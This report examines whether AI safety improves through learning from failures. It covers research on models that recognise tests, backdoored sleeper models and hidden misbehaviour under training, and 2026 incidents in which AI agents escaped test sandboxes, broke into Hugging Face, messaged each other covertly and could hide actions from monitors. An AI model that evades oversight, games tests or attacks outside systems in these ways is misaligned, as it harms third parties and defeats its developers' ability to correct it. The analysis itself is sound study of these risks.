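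He also reported that the accuracy of leading AI models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. His definition of reliability includes giving the same result twice and failing in ways people can undo. This finding supports the prediction of slow adoption, because unreliable systems are harder to sell for important work, but it also means that a system can become much more powerful without becoming much more dependable.

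Narayanan and Kapoor made their largest revision in September, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think events support their view that dangers grow gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents could do little serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks.

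These concessions weaken the first two reasons in the original essay. A system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has decided whether to trust it. Companies also skipped precautions that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, would have prevented the most prominent incident. The remaining argument is that people will react in time because early failures are small.

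The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027* and is Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponent, wrote a joint essay with them in Asterisk, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). According to its abstract, both sides agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until a much more general form of it exists, and that it will remain unsuitable for work requiring very high assurance until at least 2029. But the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, and will then become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Since both sides expect AI to behave like a normal tool at first, evidence that it has done so supports them equally.

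### Tests that a system can recognize

An AI model may be able to detect that it is being evaluated, which a car in a crash test cannot do. If the model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. This problem is separate from the one Russell raised with Pinker, that no test can simulate enough of the world.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of its automated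 safety audits. The model probably noticed more often than that, since it could recognize a test without mentioning it. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

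Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can look inside the system, as they did in this experiment. Another 2025 study by Anthropic tested this idea by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model wasn't much more capable than they were.

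### Training that hides a fault

In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky describes how market feedback could make this problem worse. In his story, companies first use AI for customer service. The systems give false information or insult people, so the companies train them not to. Complaints fall, and some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

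Later systems do scientific research and look for profitable investments. Some fake their data, and others break into bank accounts. As before, the companies penalize the misbehaviour they catch, and the number of incidents drops. But a system could respond to this training either by becoming honest or by misbehaving only when it is unlikely to be caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well.

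Suppose a monitor catches half of all misbehaviour by a developer's AI systems and records 500 incidents in a year. After the systems are trained further, it records 100 a year. If it still catches half, the true number has fallen from 1,000 to 200. But if the systems have learned to hide their misbehaviour and the monitor now catches only a tenth, the true number is still 1,000. The monitor records 100 incidents in both cases, so developers need an independent way to measure how much their monitors miss.

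Karnofsky describes a scenario without offering evidence for it, but experiments show that parts of it can happen. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. When the researchers instead trained the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect. Since the researchers planted the fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by themselves.

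In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, ran an experiment that was closer to real conditions. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception, which cut its rate of covert misbehaviour in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also began to mention more often that it was being tested, and further experiments suggested that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The training therefore probably reduced covert misbehaviour, but by less than the drop measured in the tests.

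The most serious objection to premise 4 is that AI systems may be able to learn to hide their flaws from inspectors. Engineers could trust the falling rate of boiler explosions because boilers can't do this. If AI systems can, a long and improving safety record could be much weaker evidence of safety than it was for boilers.

### A failure that nobody can correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that learning from failure will not work for the most capable AI. People can study a system, make mistakes and try again only until it becomes able to overpower humanity. Engineers therefore have to get the first such system right using only what they learned from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't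 bring back for repair if a valve sticks near Mars.

The comparison shows why experience with weak systems might not be enough. Developers can't observe what a system would do if it could escape them when it never could have. However, the argument also depends on the assumptions that such a powerful system will have goals that conflict with human survival and that nothing else, including other AI systems, will be able to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend both assumptions at length, but the one-chance argument doesn't establish either.

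Garfinkel replies that progress will probably be gradual. If so, weaker systems should show milder versions of the faults that stronger ones would have, and engineers can work on those faults before they become dangerous. He also argues that engineers can't make a system useful without improving its goals along with its abilities. For example, nobody would want a cleaning robot that smashes vases, so engineers would have to correct its goals before the product was finished. He expects that some systems will try deception while they are still bad at it, and that people will notice.

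Gradual progress helps a great deal if dangerous behaviour also appears gradually. The clumsy agents of 2026 are the kind of early warning Garfinkel predicted. But we hear only about the agents people catch, so clumsy ones will be overrepresented among known cases. And even if each new model is only slightly better than the last, one will be the first that could do irreversible damage. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument then depends on whether a system that would act against people waits until it can succeed. The evidence so far supports Garfinkel's view of present systems, but it can't show how a system would behave with abilities no system has yet had.

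### Speed and rivalry

AI can also change faster than the rules for it. A company can replace the model behind its product for every customer in a day, whereas ASME took years to agree on a boiler code and states took decades to adopt it. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives an example from computing. In November 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to measure the size of the internet, but it copied itself out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. American officials announced a Computer Emergency Response Team within about five weeks, but it started with four part-time workers, and an international system for handling such attacks took until about 2005.

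The best reply is that AI doesn't always need new laws. Negligence law already covers careless use of software, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries are regulated whether they use AI or not. These existing rules cover an AI that gives a patient the wrong dose, but they do much less about a danger inside the developer's own laboratory, where there may be no regulator with authority.

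Some writers expect governments to respond well as the danger from AI becomes obvious. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a clear sign of this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public attention can produce rules quickly, but it may fade before they have much effect.

Rivalry makes delay a greater disadvantage, so an AI developer may have a reason not to slow down alone even if it believes that everyone is moving too fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing AI down would probably be good if countries could coordinate it, but that without such coordination, development continues at "breakneck" speed.

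Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation can end a race among companies, as it did in meatpacking. They see little reason for a race among countries, because a country that neglects safety will mostly harm itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, caused no arms race. But Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, and software crosses borders more easily than radiation. Their argument works for AI in hospitals or cars but not for an agent that can attack computers anywhere in the world.

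### Complexity and coupling

Several writers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, interact in unexpected ways and can act too quickly for people to step in. Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that such an accident would eventually happen.

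The evidence for interactive complexity is strong. Nobody can read a large model's millions or billions of numerical settings and work out everything it will do, and its behaviour also depends on the users, websites and other programs it deals with. The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. Bianchi and his colleagues only predict that it will develop as more algorithms interact directly. Maas has better evidence from systems that already act at machine speed, such as trading programs, but it doesn't extend to AI in general.

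Many uses of AI have plenty of slack. If a chatbot drafts a bad letter, someone can read it and throw it away. An AI that trades shares may have no such safeguard. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, leaving people little time to react. Regulators then expanded the use of circuit breakers, which stop trading after a sudden fall. This added slack to a tightly coupled system, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft apart.

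*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), by Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy, assesses the risk of each AI application separately. This is more useful than putting all of AI in one box of Perrow's chart, which would repeat his mistake of classifying whole industries. Under this approach, coupling depends partly on choices a company can change, such as whether an agent needs permission before it spends money or runs code.

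Companies have a commercial reason to stop requiring a person to approve every step an AI agent takes, because waiting for approval makes the agent slower and more expensive. Babcock & Wilcox's reactor had a similar commercial advantage, but it left its operators only minutes to respond. Many companies also build products on the same few models, so one fault could appear in all of those products at once, which would be a common-cause failure. Buying a second AI to check the first would help little if both had the fault.

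The Foundation for American Innovation essay calls the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents a normal accident. The attack was surprising, but it lasted for days, so anyone watching closely enough would have had time to stop it, which suggests poor supervision more than tight coupling. The essay also says Perrow never considered that society might accept some accidents because redesign costs more. But his book weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of doing without it, and he was willing to tolerate many of these technologies.

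### Lessons from older disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (July 2026) reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety knowledge to apply. They also call it a misconception that disasters are usually unforeseeable. In cases such as Bhopal and the loss of *Challenger*, they argue, people knew about the hazards beforehand, but the organization's structure, politics or finances kept them from acting.

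Some argue that technology companies share conditions seen before earlier disasters. One is constant haste. In the 1960s the US Navy left safety work out of an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* so that it could return to service sooner. The submarine sank in 1968, though experts still dispute the cause. Another is a dislike of bad news. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could endanger the bank, staff changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. An AI company could similarly adjust a safety evaluation until its model passes.

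Kroll and colleagues also apply Leveson's point that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. A widely used American program selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs as intended, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. A developer that tests only the model could miss such a fault, because it lies in how the hospital uses the prediction.

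If they are right, premise 4 is largely true but doesn't support the strong claim, because the pattern AI fits would include Bhopal and *Challenger* as well as the safe airliner. Their argument is less convincing when they dismiss risks from future AI altogether. A company can learn from older disasters how to handle a known warning, but not whether a system that recognizes tests creates a new danger. Their reliance on ignored warnings is also open to the hindsight problem that Perrow pointed out.

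Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, applied high-reliability theory to AI in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2018). He noted that people always use AI within some organization, and argued that in high-risk work the AI and the people working with it must together behave like a high-reliability organization. He wanted engineers to design AI systems that help by watching for anomalies and near misses.

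This advice is sensible, but it depends on conditions that such organizations had when researchers studied them. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control had stable, well-understood equipment, whereas AI developers replace theirs every few months and admit that they don't fully understand it. Kroll and colleagues add that appointing an official critic achieves little unless the organization has agreed in advance to act on the critic's objections. A company under pressure from rivals may find that agreement hard to keep.

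### Hanson's and Weil's liability proposals

Liability might give companies a reason to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But a catastrophe would cost far more than any developer owns, which limits ordinary liability and is known as the judgment-proof problem. Two proposals try to address this by charging developers heavily for smaller harms that happen before a catastrophe.

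The economist Robin Hanson made one in *Foom Liability* (2023), named after a slang term for an AI that improves itself explosively. A developer would pay for any harm its AI caused, whether or not it had been careless, and the damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

Here *H* is the harm, *M* is a minimum amount, and *F* is a number greater than 1 that lawmakers choose. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, poor monitoring by the owner, and resistance to the owner's control. If *M* is $1 million, *H* is $9 million and *F* is 2, an accident with no warning signs costs $10 million. With five signs it costs $320 million, and with all eight it costs $2.56 billion.

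Hanson doubts that explosive self-improvement is likely. People who disagree about the danger can still accept his rule, because developers pay little extra if the warning signs never appear. But the formula is not directly tied to the size of the catastrophe, so lawmakers would have to guess at *F*.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and some are hurt. Their injuries may be modest, but the case shows that the developer released a system it couldn't control, which might have done something far worse. Under his proposal, the court would make the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe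 as well as for the injuries.

In simplified form, suppose a catastrophe would do harm *K* and has probability *r* each year, and a near miss that reaches court has probability *m*. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss, punitive damages have to be

*rK*/*m*.

If *K* is $10 trillion and *r* is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The table shows what a developer with $100 billion in assets would face, excluding ordinary damages.

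| Yearly chance of a near miss | Damages needed | Expected yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $0.1 billion |

If near misses are common, damages for them give the developer nearly the right incentive, even though it could never have paid for the catastrophe itself. This improves on ordinary punitive damages, which come too late when the first serious harm is the catastrophe. But when near misses are rare, the required damages exceed the developer's assets and the incentive weakens again. Insurance can raise the amount available for damages, but only up to what insurers can pay.

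The court also has to estimate *r*, just as a government would to set a tax on the risk, and a developer's lawyers would contest any estimate. Weil doesn't think liability is enough if the worst failures would come without smaller ones first, and he accepts that regulation would then have to do more.

If Karnofsky is right, both rules have another weakness. They reward a developer for causing fewer harms that a court can see. A developer could do this by making its systems safer or by training them until their faults no longer show, and it might not know which it had done. So neither rule can work well unless someone independent can inspect the systems, much as Hartford's inspectors looked for cracked plates before a boiler burst.

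## How markets, courts and engineers have responded to AI failures

Outsiders can inspect self-driving cars more easily than other kinds of AI. The cars use public roads, where police officers and school districts can record their mistakes, and in California a company needs a permit to run them without a driver. Chatbots talk to people in private, and AI companies test their most capable agents on their own computers. These differences have affected how quickly each kind of failure was corrected.

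### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and it was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. It had also cut the staff in each car from two people to one, and the operator of this car was watching a video on her phone.

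Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving business to a competitor and invest $400 million in that company. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early accounts to officials and reporters left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors stopped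 funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Fines played almost no part in this. Cruise paid roughly $2 million, about 0.02 percent of what General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permit mattered far more, because Cruise could not run its driverless service in its home city without it. But California acted partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging, so Cruise might have kept the permit if it had described the crash fully.

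Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the leading American robotaxi operator. Narayanan and Kapoor cite robotaxis as an industry where the market favoured the safer company, though Alphabet was also willing to fund years of losses. In a study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. A separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries.

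Waymo took part in both studies, but the differences they found are too large to dismiss for that reason. The studies don't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because they cover too few miles. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the distance in the larger study.

Waymo's recalls are less reassuring. In late 2025 it changed its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations over school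 buses since March.

Waymo's first fix also failed on freeways. Its cars drove into closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The company then tightened the limits on where its cars could go, but three more entered a closed lane on November 9. Within days, California barred Waymo from freeways, and the company stopped using them in the rest of the country. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

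This record supports the weak claim. Waymo's first fixes often fell short, but outsiders could see this, and California had the power to act. The state stopped Waymo's freeway driving within about a week of the failed fix, whereas Congress took fourteen years to replace the failed steamboat law of 1838.

### Chatbots

Because chatbot companies need no such permit, much of the legal pressure on them has come from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product with a defective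 design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court ruled on either question in Garcia's case. In November 2025, Character Technologies had stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died.

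OpenAI reacted faster to the next prominent case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued on August 26, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In court, OpenAI denies that it caused the death and blames Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Steamboat boiler makers similarly escaped blame because critics faulted the crews.

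Market feedback works badly when customers like the quality that makes a product dangerous. OpenAI's customers pushed it both towards and away from safety. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, and withdrew it within days because the update flattered people too much. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers.

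OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died. Her parents allege that the model drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Their lawyers say OpenAI already had a rule against reproducing copyrighted text that users could not override, but gave its guidance on medical advice less force. If they are right, OpenAI knew how to build a stricter safeguard and used it where copyright owners might sue.

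Another suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, nearly seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His parents allege that he had raised the subject of suicide directly with ChatGPT 23 days earlier and that the company alerted nobody, as LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports. The allegations in both cases are unproven.

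Some of the victims in these lawsuits did not use the product. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Such deaths are externalities, and parental controls would do little to prevent them.

The growing number of suits doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Some people in that position would die whatever a chatbot told them, and a chatbot may have helped others survive. OpenAI also reported that a newer model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. The company set the test and graded the results, so this is weaker evidence than Waymo's crash rates, which researchers can compare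 with police reports and insurance claims.

### AI agents

The most serious known failures of AI agents happened before release, while companies were training and testing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages.

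Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, discovered it before OpenAI, the agents' developer. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and admitted its involvement two days later.

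Other cases emerged once companies started looking. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). By September it had found a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). California alleges that in June OpenAI's models also gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

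The table lists the main events of 2026 in order.

| Date | Incident | Time to detection | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Months, in the earliest case | Disclosure on July 30; a pause of several weeks in riskier training | A fourth case, disclosed in September |
| June | OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public Australian government data | Not reported | Review of past activity after the July breach | Hugging Face breach |
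| July 9–13 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | About 10 days | Stronger isolation and monitoring; a two-week pause in some training, announced August 18 | Another escape on September 20 |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent reached the internet during training | Minutes, but the run continued for two hours | Pause in training the most capable models until October 1 | Outside reviewers reported further weaknesses on October 22 |
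| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks | Before release | OpenAI cancelled the release | GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later |

Detection improved greatly between July and September. But California alleges that nothing stopped the September run automatically, even though OpenAI had already strengthened its security. The agent reached an outside chatbot, and the run continued until human reviewers stepped in. A monitor that only raises an alarm gives people a chance to act, but a faster or more capable agent could do serious damage in two hours.

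OpenAI used the pause that followed to cut its models off from the internet and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them of the danger. This benefited people outside the company. It also shows that a repair can exist for months before it reaches the people who need it, as the Franklin Institute's findings on boilers did for years.

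METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had meanwhile reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

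OpenAI came closest to the kind of correction the strong claim requires when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted before any customer could use the model. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay must have cost OpenAI some sales.

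The replacement, GPT-6.2, was not clearly safer than the previous release, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes the two models' results as similar on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also better at hacking. If a model misbehaves as often as its predecessor but can do more damage each time, the expected harm is higher.

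### Investors and insurers

Investors did not punish OpenAI much for these incidents. The company was worth $852 billion in March 2026 and was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September, Bloomberg had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion, so the incidents may have lowered the price, but investors may never have agreed to that target, and many other things affect valuations. Revenue apparently kept growing too. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion a year in September, compared with just over $20 billion at the end of 2025.

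Economists can't run an event study on OpenAI because its shares don't trade publicly, and it has postponed a listing until 2027. Anthropic was days away from listing its shares when GPT-6.2 came out. Once those shares trade, economists will be able to measure how much an incident costs an AI developer's shareholders, as they have done for airlines and chemical companies.

Insurers have been more cautious. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley and other large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude harm caused by AI from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by one faulty model.

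When insurance excludes AI, businesses that use it can become more careful, because they will have to pay for any harm themselves. But an insurer that refuses cover has no reason to inspect the product. A few specialist insurers do test AI systems before insuring them, much as Hartford inspected boilers, but their policies are small compared with the worst losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more than 300 times OpenAI's reported cover.

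### Lawsuits, laws and voluntary promises

California could bar Waymo from freeways in days because robotaxis need a permit. A company needs no permit to train or test an AI model, so Attorney General Bonta had to sue OpenAI. He filed the suit on November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach, claiming that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and that the company had misled people about its safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

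OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the total is not a count of successful attacks. But other developers can't learn from incidents they never hear about, and officials can't consider them when deciding whether a new law is needed.

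The suit asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Courts can count violations in other ways, and California also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most, since it would set conditions on future work, as a permit does, rather than penalize past violations.

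California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if these show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses therefore fall outside the law, whereas aviation regulators encourage pilots to report mistakes that hurt nobody.

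The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum fine depends on the company's revenue and not on the harm, it gives a developer little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe, as with ordinary liability.

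Other officials are still gathering information. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed in September that the agency is investigating several AI developers. A coalition of 15 states wants answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida went further and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over chatbots in June. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks from the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

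The federal government's main response was a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. Companies can also weaken such commitments, as Anthropic did with an earlier one. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it revised the policy so that it would have to pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning may be sound, since one company's pause achieves less if a careless rival carries on, but the revised pledge gives the least protection when competitors are closest.

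### Two readings of the agent incidents

On an optimistic reading, the events of 2026 fit the predictions of Garfinkel and of Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents misbehaved while they were still clumsy, nobody is known to have died, and developers made some sacrifices in response. OpenAI twice paused training, cancelled a release and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It did most of this before any court or regulator ordered it to, and it did more than a company that cared only about this quarter's sales would have done.

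The same events also support a more pessimistic reading. The victim was the first to find the July breach, and another escape followed in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. The developers chose how long to pause, what to disclose and when to resume. OpenAI restarted training eleven days after the September incident, and its next model was no better aligned on most tests. If companies correct failures only when doing so does not hurt their business too much, they may stop correcting them when a rival gets ahead.

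OpenAI acted voluntarily, but that doesn't show which side is right. Waymo's halt outside California was voluntary too, but regulators could have imposed one if it had refused. The pessimists have the better case so far, because a correction should make the same kind of failure rarer, and there is not yet evidence that it has. However, six months is a short time to judge, and cutting detection time from ten days to minutes is a substantial improvement.

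Incident counts alone can't show whether AI agents are behaving better. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September, but a company that searches its records harder will find more incidents even if its agents have improved. Agents also do more work each month. If incidents rise from 30 to 60 while the hours of work triple, the rate has fallen by a third. To make the figures comparable, developers would need to publish incidents per hour of agent activity, using the same definition and monitoring each time.

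Agents may learn to hide, as Karnofsky fears, so developers would also need to know how many incidents their monitors miss. Outside testers could stage 100 escapes without telling the staff on duty, then count how many the monitors caught and how many runs stopped automatically. Detecting fewer real incidents would be good news only if the monitors kept catching most of the staged escapes as models became more capable. This test is more urgent because there are signs that GPT-6.2 can evade some monitors.

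Repairs also need independent checks. OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, study its internal models, training data and monitoring, according to Inc. Russia. This is much more access than outsiders had before. But Apollo can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Under these limits, Apollo could find some faults but could not certify OpenAI's systems as a whole.

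Good records also protect against blaming AI for failures it did not cause. In November 2026, after several unrelated computer outages, the US Secretary of Homeland Security passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The companies and agencies involved traced the outages to ordinary causes, such as a router installation at the FAA and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase.

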